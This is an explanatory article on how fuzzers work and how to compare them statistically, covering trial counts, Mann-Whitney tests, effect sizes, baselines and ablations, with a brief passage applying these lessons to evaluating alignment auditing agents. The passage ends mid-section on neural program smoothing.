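# Statistical rigor in benchmarking fuzzers, and what it implies for evaluating alignment auditing agents

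## How fuzzers work and how two of them are compared

Fuzzing is a way to test software. A tool called a fuzzer runs the software, called the target program, on very large numbers of partly random inputs and records which inputs make it fail. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) traces the method to FUZZ, a tool that Miller and colleagues wrote in the early 1990s to test the reliability of UNIX programs. Developers of web browsers and the Linux kernel now routinely fuzz their code, and Google runs fuzzers continuously on more than 1,200 open-source projects. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), counted more than 280 fuzzing papers published over six years at leading security and software engineering conferences.

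Most of these papers present a new or modified fuzzer and claim that it does better than its predecessors. Theory offers little support for such a claim, so researchers run the new tool and an old one and compare the results. Much can go wrong in that experiment, mostly because of how fuzzers work.

### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer starts from one or more seeds, which are sample inputs such as a small image file. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a fuzzer released in 2013 and the one that researchers most often extend and compare with, starts from an empty file if the user supplies nothing. The seeds go into a queue, and the fuzzer then repeats five steps until it runs out of time:

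1. Choose an input from the queue.
2. Mutate it, that is, change it slightly at random.
3. Run the target program on the result.
4. If the program crashes, save the input, because a developer can use it to reproduce the failure.
5. If the program does not crash but does something new, add the input to the queue, so that later rounds can build on it. Otherwise discard it.

AFL's mutations flip single bits, add or subtract small integers, substitute boundary values, and delete or insert blocks of bytes. *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) also lists operators that swap two blocks, insert an entry from a dictionary, or copy a block from one seed into another.

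A crash is an abrupt stop, for instance because the program tried to access memory it isn't allowed to use. Many bugs don't cause a crash. For example, a program that reads past the end of an array may use whatever data is there and keep running. Fuzzing researchers therefore often compile the target program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that report such errors when they happen. *AddressSanitizer*, part of the LLVM compiler project, detects out-of-bounds reads and writes, use of memory the program has already released, and several related errors. It typically halves the program's speed, so the fuzzer tests fewer inputs in the same time. According to LLVM, the project's own fuzzer, libFuzzer, reports sanitizer failures as well as crashes.

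Most modern fuzzers decide what counts as new in step 5 by measuring coverage, the amount of the target program's code that the inputs have executed. Coverage can be counted in lines, basic blocks (stretches of code with no jump in them) or edges (transitions from one block to the next). AFL inserts a few instructions at each branch point to count how often the program takes each edge. It keeps an input that takes a new edge, or that takes a known edge a markedly different number of times than earlier inputs did. AFL would count an increase from one to two as markedly different, but not an increase from 101 to 102.

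A fuzzer that relies on light measurements like these is called a greybox fuzzer. A blackbox fuzzer records only whether the program crashed, and a whitebox fuzzer analyses the code, for example by solving for an input that satisfies a given condition. Collecting more information takes time on every input, so a cruder fuzzer can perform better by running far more inputs.

### A worked example, and where chance enters

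Böhme and colleagues illustrate the loop with a tiny program that reads a four-character word and crashes only on "bad!". The program checks the characters in order and stops at the first mismatch. Each character has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) possible words, and a tool that guessed whole words at random would need that many attempts on average.

Suppose a greybox fuzzer starts from the seed "good", and each mutation replaces the character at one of the four positions, picked at random, with a random character. The chance that a mutation turns "good" into "bood" is 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024. The fuzzer keeps "bood" because it passes the first check and so executes code that "good" never reached. The chance is again 1 in 1,024 for each of the next steps, from "bood" to "baod", then to "badd", and then to "bad!".

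If a step succeeds with probability *p* per input, the expected number of inputs *E* satisfies *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, because the fuzzer always tries one input and with probability 1 − *p* is back where it was. So *E* = 1/*p*, which is 1,024 inputs for each step. All four steps take 4,096 inputs on average if the fuzzer always works on the most advanced word it has, about a millionth of the number that blind guessing needs.

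The saving occurs only if partly correct guesses execute new code in the target program. SWEN90006's *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a chapter of course notes, rewrites the program so that it compares all four characters in a single operation. Only "bad!" then executes new code, and the greybox fuzzer does no better than random guessing.

The figure of 4,096 is an average, and single trials vary widely around it. According to SWEN90006, the chance of having made the first step passes one half after about 700 inputs. The mean is higher, at 1,024, because a minority of trials take much longer. For all four steps together, the standard deviation is about 2,050 inputs, half the mean. Roughly one trial in seven would hit the crash within 2,000 inputs, and one in eleven would not have hit it after 7,000. If someone compared two fuzzers using one trial of each, one could therefore appear three times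 as fast as the other even if they were identical.

Even 4,096 is a best case. The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing* has a runnable version in which the mutator also inserts and deletes characters, often makes several changes at once, and draws evenly from everything in the queue. In its printed run, 30,000 inputs without coverage feedback got past only the first check. With feedback, the same number of inputs got as far as "bad4u", one character short of the crash. Fuzzing real software adds sources of randomness besides the mutations. Schloegel and colleagues mention the operating system's scheduling of processes, calls to the clock, and files shared between processes.

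A fuzzer's designers must also decide how much effort to spend on each input, or seed, in the queue. AFL and AFLFast, Böhme and colleagues' modification of AFL, differ in this decision, and much of what follows uses the comparison between them as a test case. AFL generates about the same number of new inputs from a seed every time that seed comes up. If that number is 65,536, the fuzzer needs about 262,000 inputs to reach "bad!", because it keeps generating inputs from each word long after it has found the next one. AFLFast starts with very few inputs per seed and increases the number exponentially each time the seed comes up. It also generates fewer inputs from seeds whose path through the program has already received more than its share. In the example, these changes reduce the total to about 4,000.

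AFL wastes considerable effort on real programs, which AFLFast is meant to avoid. When Böhme and colleagues ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the symbols in a compiled file, 30% of the paths it found were exercised by only one input each, while 10% were exercised by between 1,000 and 100,000. They reported that AFLFast produced at least ten times as many "unique" crashes as AFL. But AFLFast mutates inputs in the same way as AFL, so they expected both tools to find the same bugs eventually, with AFLFast finding them sooner. If they are right, whether an experiment shows a difference between the tools depends on how long it runs.

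### Five choices in a comparison

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, break the comparison of two fuzzers down into five choices.

The baseline is the tool that the new fuzzer is compared against. When the new fuzzer modifies an older one, as AFLFast modifies AFL, the older one is the natural baseline because the modification is then the only difference between them.

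The experimenter also has to pick target programs to represent all the software people might fuzz. A fuzzer that outperforms another on programs that read compiled files may not do so on programs that decode video.

Users want a fuzzer to find distinct bugs, but these are hard to count because many different inputs can trigger the same bug, and nobody has a full list of the bugs in a real program. Researchers therefore often use proxy measures, such as the number of crashing inputs or the coverage, which are easy to count and they hope will track the number of distinct bugs.

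The settings are chiefly the seeds and the time limit, meaning how long the fuzzer may run. (Both words have a second sense that can mislead a newcomer. In LLVM's manual for libFuzzer, the option "-seed" sets the random-number generator and "-timeout" limits the time spent on a single input.)

Finally, the experimenter chooses the number of trials and a statistical test. A trial is one complete run of one fuzzer on one target program. In its glossary for FuzzBench, a service for comparing fuzzers, Google requires the same number of trials for every pairing of fuzzer and program, and the same time for each trial, typically 24 hours. The test estimates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur if the two fuzzers performed equally well. The effect size separately measures how large the difference is, because a real difference can be too small to matter.

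Repeating trials greatly increases the processor time an experiment needs. Comparing two fuzzers on five programs, with thirty 24-hour trials of each fuzzer on each program, takes 7,200 hours of processor time for a single set of seeds. This helps explain why authors run smaller experiments.

The table sets the original evaluation of AFLFast, as Klees and colleagues record it, beside the experiment that they ran themselves.

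| Choice | Original evaluation of AFLFast | Klees and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | AFL | AFL; in some experiments also AFL without coverage feedback |
| Target programs | 6 real programs | nm, objdump, cxxfilt, gif2png, FFmpeg |
| Measure | crashes with distinct coverage, partly matched to bugs by hand | crashes with distinct coverage; for cxxfilt also bugs, identified by the patches that fixed them |
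| Seeds | an empty file | an empty file, existing files, and files made for the purpose |
| Time limit | 6 or 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Trials | 8, with no measure of spread | generally at least 30, with a statistical test |

### Two reviews of the published experiments

Klees and colleagues surveyed 32 papers published between 2012 and 2018 and found that none made all five choices properly. They began with ten influential papers from top security venues, followed citations to and from those papers, and checked the result with a keyword search. This procedure favors papers that other researchers noticed, so if anything the 32 should be better than average.

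To find out whether such lapses matter in practice, they compared AFL with AFLFast, using more than 50,000 processor hours. They chose AFL because 14 of the 32 papers had used it as a baseline, and AFLFast because its code was public and closely comparable. They ran each target program on a single machine so that hardware differences could not favor either fuzzer. They were not trying to replicate the AFLFast paper, since the version of AFL they used already included some of AFLFast's ideas. An experiment with one pair of fuzzers and five programs can establish that a poor choice leads to a wrong conclusion, but not how many of the 32 papers reached one.

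Six years later, Schloegel and colleagues checked whether practice had improved and found that many of the lapses were still common. They collected all 289 fuzzing papers they could find from 2018 to 2023 at four security and three software engineering conferences, using preprints where the 2023 proceedings were not yet out. They then read a random sample of 150 by hand. Because the sample was random, their percentages are fair estimates for those conferences, unlike percentages from a collection built by following citations.

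The reviewers also tried to reproduce the results of eight papers. They ran ten 24-hour trials with one processor core per fuzzer, unless a paper's own settings seemed sensible. Crucial parts of the published code for one tool, SoFi, were missing, so they could only study the paper. They wrote to the research group behind each paper, and five replied. The reviewers chose these eight papers because something in each evaluation had caught their attention during the reading, so the sample is not random. It illustrates particular mistakes well but is a poor basis for estimating how much of the field would fail to reproduce.

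### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model with tools that investigates another language model, the target model, for hidden or unwanted behavior. It sends prompts, processes the replies, uses its other tools, and reports what it found. Comparing two such agents takes the same form as comparing two fuzzers. The agent's output involves random sampling, so two runs on the same target model can go differently. The behavior may appear in only a few of the possible conversations, and the agent has a limited number of turns or tokens to find it. No one has a complete list of what is wrong with a target model; even researchers who have planted an unwanted behavior know only about that one. So the experimenter again has to choose a baseline, a set of target models, a measure of success, the starting instructions, the budget, and enough runs to tell a difference from luck. Success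 is harder to judge than with fuzzers, because a crash leaves little room for argument, whereas a person or another language model has to decide whether the agent's report describes the right behavior.

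## Variation between runs, number of trials and statistical tests

Two trials of the same fuzzer on the same program, with the same seed input and time limit, can find very different numbers of crashing inputs. Klees and colleagues ran AFL and AFLFast on nm in 24-hour trials that started from an empty file. One AFL trial found just over 1,200 crashing inputs, and one AFLFast trial found around 800. A researcher who had run only these two trials would have concluded that AFL finds 50% more crashing inputs. Over 30 trials of each fuzzer, the median number of crashing inputs was 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast.

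Luck can also make two fuzzers look different when they differ little or not at all. On FFmpeg, AFL's best trial found about 550 crashes and AFLFast's worst found about 150, but their medians were close (382.5 and 369.5).

Data from Klees and colleagues show that luck does not average out over a day of fuzzing, even though a fuzzer makes millions of random choices. They had considered such averaging as a possible defense of single trials. A likely reason it fails is that the choices build on each other, so one early find can change the rest of the trial.

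Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues (2021), in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!*, observed similar variation in the time needed to find a single bug. They ran eight tools, all versions of AFL or fuzzers derived from it, on 42 small programs with one known bug each. Each tool had 30 trials of up to 24 hours on each program. Every tool had programs on which its fastest and slowest trials differed by nearly 24 hours, counting a trial that never found the bug as 24 hours. No tool found bugs consistently in all its trials.

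Averaging over many trials helps, but an average can still mislead. In thirty 24-hour trials on gif2png, the median was 51 crashes for AFLFast and 39 for AFL, a difference of 30%. Klees and colleagues applied a statistical test and could not rule out that this difference was due to chance.

### The Mann-Whitney U test

They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which they took from Arcuri and Briand's *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (2011). The guide is for software engineers who evaluate programs that make random choices.

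The better-known t-test compares means, and with few trials it relies on the results having a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Arcuri and Briand point out that test results are often far from normal. For example, the number of inputs needed for each step towards "bad!" has a geometric distribution, in which the most likely outcome is success on the first input. The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the results, so the shape of the distribution matters much less.

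Suppose that two fuzzers, A and B, get five trials each and find the following numbers of crashes.

| Fuzzer | Crashes in each trial | Rank among all ten trials | Sum of ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 310, 420, 450, 510, 640 | 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 35 |
| B | 190, 260, 330, 400, 470 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 20 |

The test then goes as follows:

1. Sort all ten results and number them from 1 (lowest) to 10. Tied results share the average of their ranks.
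2. Add up A's ranks, which gives 35.
3. Subtract 15, the smallest sum that five ranks can have (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5). The result is *U* = 20. This is also the number of pairs, out of the 25 that combine one trial of A with one of B, in which A found more crashes.
4. Work out how often chance alone would produce a *U* at least as far from the middle value of 12.5. If the fuzzers perform equally well, A's five trials are equally likely to occupy any five of the ten ranks, and there are 252 ways to choose five from ten. In 19 of them *U* is 20 or more, and in another 19 it is 5 or less.

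The *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the fuzzers perform equally well, is 38/252, or 0.15. That is above 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance. Fuzzer A's median is more than a third higher than B's (450 against 330), but five trials are too few to rule out chance.

Arcuri and Briand stress that the t-test and the Mann-Whitney test measure different things and can disagree. If fuzzer A finds 100 crashes in every trial, while fuzzer B finds 90 in nine trials out of ten and 1,000 in the tenth, B has the higher mean (181), but A finds more crashes in 90% of the pairs that match a trial of A with a trial of B. Given enough trials, the t-test would favor B and the Mann-Whitney test would favor A. Someone who fuzzes a program once before a release would be better off with A, and someone who pools the results of many machines might prefer B. Schloegel and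 colleagues describe the Mann-Whitney test as a test for a difference in medians, but Arcuri and Briand note that this is only correct if the two distributions have the same shape.

### Effect size

Two different fuzzers almost never have exactly the same distribution of results, so with enough trials nearly every comparison becomes significant, however small the difference. Arcuri and Briand therefore recommend also reporting an effect size called A12, which the statisticians Vargha and Delaney proposed. A12 is the probability that a random trial of A gives a higher result than a random trial of B, with ties counted half. In the example A won 20 of 25 pairs, so the estimate of A12 is 0.8. With *m* trials of A, *n* trials of B and a rank sum *R* for A, the formula is

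A12 = (*R*/*m* − (*m* + 1)/2) / *n*,

which gives (35/5 − 3)/5 = 0.8 again. A value of 0.5 means that neither fuzzer tends to do better. Paaßen and colleagues quote Vargha and Delaney's thresholds of 0.56 for a small effect, 0.64 for a medium one and 0.71 for a large one.

A12 has no unit, so it can be compared between programs. Arcuri and Briand give an example where two tools need on average 100 and 1 test cases to find a failure in one program, and 100,000 and 200,000 in another. The difference in test cases is about a thousand times larger on the second program, but the faster tool on each program is a hundred times as fast as the other on the first and only twice as fast on the second.

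A12 does not measure how far apart the two fuzzers' results are. It equals 1 whenever every trial of A beats every trial of B, whether by one crash or by a thousand, so a reader also needs the medians. With few trials, A12 is also a rough estimate. Arcuri and Briand suggest giving a confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in, say, 95% of repeated experiments. If the estimate is 0.54 and the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.59, the difference is not significant because the interval includes 0.5.

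For results with only two values, such as whether a fuzzer found a particular bug within the time limit, Arcuri and Briand recommend Fisher's exact test. Suppose fuzzer A finds the bug in 8 of 10 trials and fuzzer B in 3 of 10. If the 11 successes had fallen at random among the 20 trials, a split at least this uneven would occur 7% of the time, so the difference is not quite significant at the 5% level. The usual effect size for such results is the odds ratio. The odds of success are 8 to 2 for A and 3 to 7 for B, so the odds ratio is about 9.

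### The smallest *p*-value a small experiment can give

With very few trials, the Mann-Whitney test cannot give a significant result, however much the fuzzers differ. Schloegel and colleagues give the example of two fuzzers with three trials each. One covered 1000, 1001 and 1002 units of code, and the other covered 1205, 1207 and 1208. The fuzzers clearly perform differently, but the test result is not significant at the 5% level.

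To see why, take *n* trials of each fuzzer and assume no ties. There are (2*n* choose *n*) ways to choose which *n* of the 2*n* ranks belong to the first fuzzer, all equally likely if the fuzzers are equal. The most extreme result is complete separation, and only two of the arrangements show it, one with each fuzzer on top. The smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is therefore

*p*(min) = 2 / (2*n* choose *n*).

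This is 2/20 = 0.10 for *n* = 3 trials, 2/70 = 0.029 for *n* = 4, 2/252 = 0.008 for *n* = 5, and about 0.00001 for *n* = 10.

Three trials per fuzzer therefore cannot produce a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level. With four, the result is significant only if every trial of one fuzzer beats every trial of the other, since a single pair that goes the other way raises *p* to 0.057. With five, at most two of the 25 pairs may go the other way. Schloegel and colleagues found that 22 of the 150 papers they read (15%), or two fifths of those that used a statistical test, used the Mann-Whitney test with five or fewer trials. When such a paper reports no significant difference, that is very weak evidence that the fuzzers perform equally well.

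### How many trials are enough

The number of trials an experiment needs depends on the smallest difference it should detect. An experiment's power is the probability that it gives a significant result when a difference of a given size exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. Noether (1987) provides a widely used approximation for the number of trials needed, which is available in the statistics language R as the function *noether*.

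The reasoning behind it is short. If the two fuzzers are equal and each gets *n* trials, the estimate of A12 varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(6*n*). To be significant at the 5% level, the estimate has to lie at least 1.96 standard deviations from 0.5. For that to happen in 80% of experiments, the true A12 has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations further out, so 2.80 in total. Setting A12 − 0.5 = 2.80/√(6*n*) and solving for *n* gives

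*n* = 2.80² / (6 × (A12 − 0.5)²) ≈ 1.31 / (A12 − 0.5)².

| True A12 | Trials needed per fuzzer |
| --- | --- |
| 0.56 (small effect) | 364 |
| 0.64 (medium effect) | 67 |
| 0.70 | 33 |
| 0.71 (large effect) | 30 |
| 0.80 | 15 |

The 30 trials that Klees and colleagues used are therefore just enough to detect what Vargha and Delaney call a large effect. Ten trials, the minimum that Schloegel and colleagues recommend, are enough only if A12 is about 0.86 or higher. They add that a fuzzer that only slightly outperforms its rivals may need far more than ten, and they suggest calculating the number in advance as an alternative to the fixed minimum.

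If the true A12 is 0.7 and each fuzzer gets ten trials, the power formula in *A Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Test for Latent Variables* gives the experiment about a one in three chance of detecting the difference. With ten trials each, a result is significant only if one fuzzer wins at least 77 of the 100 pairs of trials. So every experiment that detects this difference in the right direction reports an A12 of at least 0.77, which exaggerates the true value of 0.7. If researchers publish mainly their significant results, the literature will contain improvements that look larger than they are.

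The calculation also helps interpret results that are not significant. With 30 trials of each fuzzer, *p* is above 0.05 whenever the estimated A12 lies between about 0.35 and 0.65. So AFLFast could have a medium-sized advantage on gif2png that this experiment was too small to establish.

Noether's formula is approximate. Happ, Bathke and Brunner (2018), in *Optimal Sample Size Planning for the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney-Test*, point out that it uses the spread A12 would have if the fuzzers were equal, although the purpose is to plan for the case where they are not. The real spread can be quite different, so an experiment may have more or fewer trials than it needs. Their method starts from existing data for the reference group. The experimenter changes those data by the smallest improvement that would matter, then calculates A12 and its spread from the original and changed data. In their example,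 a trial of an epilepsy drug, they halve each patient's number of seizures instead of subtracting a fixed number, because two fewer seizures would help a patient who has three but hardly help one who has twenty. Multiplying also suits crash counts better than adding a fixed number, since AFL's median was 6.5 on objdump and 448 on nm. Someone with old AFL data could multiply each count by 1.2, for example, and calculate how many trials it takes to detect a 20% gain.

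Paaßen and colleagues show how a ranking of fuzzers can change with the number of trials. On each of their 42 programs they ranked the tools by how quickly they found the bug, using Mann-Whitney tests and A12, and then averaged the ranks. They did this with the first five trials and with larger numbers, up to all 30. With ten trials, AFL++ (AFL extended with ideas from many research fuzzers) was slightly better than AFL and FairFuzz (a version of AFL that concentrates on rarely executed branches), and both were clearly better than AFLFast. With 30, AFL++ was still ahead of AFL and FairFuzz, but AFLFast had caught up with those two. A paper with only ten trials could therefore have reported that AFLFast was worse than AFL, the tool it was built on.

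These tools are closely related, so their ranks swap more easily than those of very different fuzzers would. Paaßen and colleagues also looked at only one sequence of trials. Drawing many random sets of ten from the 30 trials would have shown how often a ranking based on ten is wrong.

They also compared their ranking with a simpler one based on the average number of bugs found. AFL++ came third of eight in their ranking and seventh by the average. They attribute the difference to the average including results that are not statistically significant. That is probably only part of the explanation, because their ranking rewards speed, while the average counts only whether a tool found the bug within the time limit. AFL++ also dropped below AFLFast and FairFuzz when they applied significance tests to found-or-not results.

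### Permutation and bootstrap tests

Schloegel and colleagues recommend two alternatives to the Mann-Whitney test. Klees and colleagues had mentioned both, without deciding which was best.

A permutation test uses the actual values instead of their ranks. In the example with five trials each, A's mean was 466 crashes and B's was 330, a difference of 136. If the fuzzers are equal, the labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary, so the experimenter calculates the difference in means for all 252 ways of assigning five of the ten results to A. The difference is at least 136 in either direction in 30 of them, so the *p*-value is 30/252 = 0.12, a little lower than the 0.15 from the Mann-Whitney test. With more trials there are too many arrangements to list, so a computer draws a few thousand at random.

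A bootstrap treats the measured results as a stand-in for all the results the fuzzer could have produced. A computer draws five values at random from A's five results, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for B and calculates the difference between the two means. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form a confidence interval.

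Neither method makes up for a lack of data. Schloegel and colleagues present them as a way to avoid the problems of running only three trials per fuzzer, but an exact permutation test has the same minimum *p*-value as the Mann-Whitney test. Six results can be relabeled in only 20 ways, and two of those are as extreme as complete separation, so *p* is again at least 0.10.

The bootstrap has no such limit, but it can be overconfident. In the five-trial example, the simple interval for the difference in means runs from roughly 10 to 265 crashes. Because the interval excludes zero, the difference counts as significant, whereas neither of the other tests found a significant difference. Five results contain few of the extreme values that a fuzzer occasionally produces, so resampling them understates the real spread. Schloegel and colleagues propose a more careful version that resamples the t statistic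 (the difference divided by its estimated error). In their three-trial example, an ordinary t-test would also have given a tiny *p*-value, about four in a billion, but only by assuming that the results are normally distributed, which nobody can check with three values. For experiments of this size, running more trials helps more than switching to a different test.

### Many comparisons at once

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when two fuzzers are equal. If an experimenter tests them separately on each of five programs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With twenty programs it is 64%. Comparing more fuzzers also increases the number of tests, and so the number of false alarms. Paaßen and colleagues compared eight fuzzers in pairs on 42 programs, which takes 1,176 tests. If all eight were equal, about 59 of these tests would be significant.

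The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, each *p*-value has to be below 0.005 instead of 0.05. This stricter threshold can be impossible to reach with few trials. Four trials per fuzzer can't give a *p*-value below 0.029, so with only two tests (and a threshold of 0.025) nothing can be significant. With five trials, nothing can be significant if there are seven or more tests.

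To compare several fuzzers on one program, Schloegel and colleagues recommend two stages. The first is a bootstrap version of the analysis of variance (ANOVA), a single test for any difference among the fuzzers. If it finds one, a second test identifies which pairs differ. The Tukey-Kramer method is suited to comparing every pair, and the Dunnett method to comparing every fuzzer with a single reference, such as the new fuzzer. The bootstrap versions of these methods simulate the whole set of comparisons many times and record the largest test statistic each time. A difference then counts as significant only if its test statistic exceeds the largest that chance would usually produce across all the comparisons.

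Paaßen and colleagues kept the usual threshold of 0.05 for their main results but also tried stricter ones. At 0.05, AFL++ was clearly third. At thresholds between 0.0005 and 0.000005, it was about level with AFL.

A significance threshold also matters less to some readers than to others. Arcuri and Briand give the example of a comparison with *p* = 0.06. A researcher who wants to establish that a new technique works should not yet claim that it does, but a developer choosing between two tools that cost the same should take the one that did better, because at worst it will probably bring no advantage.

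### What researchers do in practice

Arcuri and Briand reviewed papers from 2009 in two leading software engineering venues and a smaller specialized one, and found 16 that used randomized algorithms. Half of these relied on a single run for at least some of their results, and only five used a statistical test. None reported a standardized effect size such as A12. The abstract of the longer journal version, *A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms*, reports the same tendency for 2009 and 2010 together.

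Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 fuzzing papers and found that 17 did not mention the number of trials, which they took to mean that there was only one. Twelve of the other 15 gave no measure of how much the trials varied. The remaining three reported confidence intervals but left readers to judge by eye whether the fuzzers differed.

Paaßen and colleagues then examined eight newer fuzzers from leading security conferences. None of the evaluations used 30 trials, and only one reported a standardized effect size.

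The review by Schloegel and colleagues is the largest. In their sample of 150 papers from 2018 to 2023:

- 55% used fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment, and 14% did not state the number
- 63% used no statistical test
- 73% gave no measure of uncertainty, such as a standard deviation or an interval in a plot
- 10% reported A12, and another 2% some other effect size

Every paper that tested for significance used the Mann-Whitney test, except one that reported *p*-values without saying where they came from.

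Reporting seems to have improved since the earlier fuzzing review. The share of papers that don't state the number of trials fell from 53% to 14%, and the share with some measure of uncertainty rose from 9% to 27%. The two reviews selected their papers differently, so the comparison is rough, but selection alone is unlikely to explain changes this large. Still, five years after Klees and colleagues published their advice, most papers in the sample did not follow it. Schloegel and colleagues think the wording may have contributed. Klees and colleagues asked for a "sufficient" number of trials, and authors took this to mean anything from three to twenty.

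### The cost of more trials

The obvious objection to running many trials is the computing time. Paaßen and colleagues used more than 280,000 processor hours, or about 32 processor years. Detecting a small effect (A12 = 0.56) takes 364 trials of each fuzzer, or about 17,500 hours for two fuzzers on a single program.

Arcuri and Briand reply that software experiments do not involve human subjects, so computing power is the only limit, and that thousands of runs should be no problem for most questions in software engineering. They make an exception for cases such as embedded systems, where each test can be very expensive. Their reply suits experiments that finish in seconds or minutes, but fuzzing belongs with the exceptions. Running two fuzzers for a thousand 24-hour trials each would take 48,000 hours per program, almost as much as Klees and colleagues used for their entire study.

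Thirty trials can run in parallel because they are independent, so a machine with enough processor cores to run 24 at once completes them in two days.

Paaßen and colleagues advise favoring more trials over longer ones when resources are very short. Ten trials of 24 hours take the same total time as 30 trials of eight hours, but by Noether's formula, detecting a difference requires an A12 of about 0.86 with the first design and only 0.71 with the second. Paaßen and colleagues varied the number of trials and their length in separate analyses, and did not compare designs with equal total time. They also found that trials shorter than eight hours could mislead on their programs, which are simpler than most real software. Other programs may need a longer minimum, since the order of two fuzzers can still change late in a trial.

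## Baselines, seeds, time limits and computing resources

A statistical test can rule out luck as the cause of a difference between two fuzzers, but not other causes. The new fuzzer may include changes besides the one its authors want to test. It may also have started from better seeds, run for a length of time that happened to suit it, or had more computing power. A difference with one of these causes will appear again if the experiment is repeated in the same way, so running more trials won't expose the problem.

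### Testing one idea at a time

Jauernig, Jakobovic and colleagues (2022), in *DARWIN*, presented a modified AFL that learns which mutations to use. AFL picks its mutation operators at random throughout a trial. DARWIN adjusts the selection to the target program with an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Start with a list that marks each mutation operator as on or off. The fuzzer picks at random among the operators that are on.
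2. Make four copies of the list, and in each copy switch one randomly chosen operator.
3. Fuzz with each list for a while and count the new paths through the program.
4. Keep the best of the five lists and go back to step 2.

In 24-hour trials on ten programs, the fuzzer DARWIN covered on average 1.73% more edges than AFL and 6.77% more than MOpt, an earlier fuzzer that also learns which mutations to use. Jauernig and colleagues then ran ten six-hour trials per program on FuzzBench, where DARWIN had the highest median coverage on 15 of 19 programs.

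Schloegel and colleagues repeated the FuzzBench experiment with 24-hour trials. DARWIN again ranked first overall, but by a smaller margin. It came first on nine of 18 programs, and its lead was statistically significant on only four. The results after six hours didn't match the original ones either.

MOpt did much better in the repeated experiment than in the original. Jauernig and colleagues had ported MOpt to a newer version of AFL, but their port used only 8 of the 15 mutation operators, most likely because of a programming error. Some of DARWIN's 6.77% lead over MOpt may therefore come from the missing operators.

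To test the evolutionary algorithm separately, the reviewers then built a version of DARWIN that changes the operator weights randomly at fixed intervals, without learning from the results. They found no significant difference between this version and the original, so they could not attribute any advantage DARWIN has over AFL to the evolutionary algorithm.

Jauernig and colleagues recognized the need for such a test, writing that a mutation scheduler has to show that adapting the selection outperforms choosing at random. They compared DARWIN with AFL and with AFL-S, a version of AFL whose operator probabilities they had optimized in advance. But neither AFL nor AFL-S changes its probabilities during a trial, so DARWIN differs from both in two ways: it changes the selection, and it uses feedback to decide how. AFL-S was also a weak baseline, because its optimized probabilities did worse than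 AFL's original ones. DARWIN led AFL-S by 4.38%, which was more than its lead over AFL.

The comparison with the random version doesn't prove that the evolutionary algorithm is useless. Ten trials, the reviewers' default, can reliably detect only a very large effect, and DARWIN's whole advantage over AFL was small. Still, researchers who propose a new technique are responsible for showing that it contributes something.

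Schloegel and colleagues recommend an ablation study for this purpose, in which the experimenter compares the complete new fuzzer with versions that each lack one component. Comparing the new fuzzer only with the older one measures the combined effect of every change, including details that its developers consider unimportant. DARWIN, for instance, also uses a different random-number generator from AFL's, although Jauernig and colleagues measured its effect on speed and found it negligible.

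Components that the fuzzer can't run without have to be replaced rather than just removed. A fuzzer has to choose its mutations somehow, so the reviewers replaced the evolutionary choice with a random one. The order of the steps can also affect the results. If two components help only in combination, adding either one alone to the old fuzzer shows no gain, but removing either one from the new fuzzer shows a loss.

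### Outdated and missing baselines

Modern JavaScript engines contain just-in-time compilers, which translate a script into machine code while it runs. FuzzJIT, published in 2023, looks for bugs in these compilers and builds on Fuzzilli, an established fuzzer for JavaScript engines. According to Schloegel and colleagues, the FuzzJIT paper reports that FuzzJIT covered 33% more code than Fuzzilli in JavaScriptCore (the engine in Safari), 21% more in V8 (Chrome) and 16% more in SpiderMonkey (Firefox). When Schloegel and colleagues ran both tools, FuzzJIT covered 2%, 3% and 12% less code than Fuzzilli, respectively.

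They suspect that the original comparison used an old version of Fuzzilli. The FuzzJIT paper took its comparison fuzzers from UniFuzz, a benchmark collection that contains an outdated Fuzzilli, while FuzzJIT itself builds on a more recent version. If the comparison did use the old version, the reported gain would include improvements made by Fuzzilli's own developers. FuzzJIT's developers did not respond to a request for help, so this remains a guess.

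An old copy of Fuzzilli is probably not the full explanation. The FuzzJIT paper also reports that 90% to 97% of the scripts FuzzJIT generates run without an uncaught error, compared with 63% to 64% for Fuzzilli. The reviewers measured 64% to 66% for FuzzJIT and about 67% for Fuzzilli. Fuzzilli's figures hardly changed between the two experiments, but FuzzJIT's fell by 24 to 33 percentage points, which an old copy of Fuzzilli can't have caused.

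The published code for Firm-AFL, a fuzzer for the software in routers and similar devices, runs the new method on AFL 2.52b but the baseline on AFL 2.06b. The reviewers could not measure how much this difference in versions matters because configuration files and documentation were missing.

Of the 150 papers that Schloegel and colleagues read, 20% left at least one relevant state-of-the-art fuzzer out of the comparison, and 3% did not compare the new tool with the one it was built on. Which fuzzers are relevant is partly a matter of judgment, but there is little doubt that the one a new tool was built on is relevant.

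### The dispute over neural program smoothing

Researchers who repeat an experiment can also get the baseline wrong, as a dispute over machine learning in fuzzing shows. *NEUZZ* (2018) introduced neural program smoothing, in which the fuzzer trains a neural network to predict which edges of the target program an input will execute. The network's output changes smoothly with its input, so the fuzzer can calculate which bytes most influence a given edge, and it mutates those bytes first.

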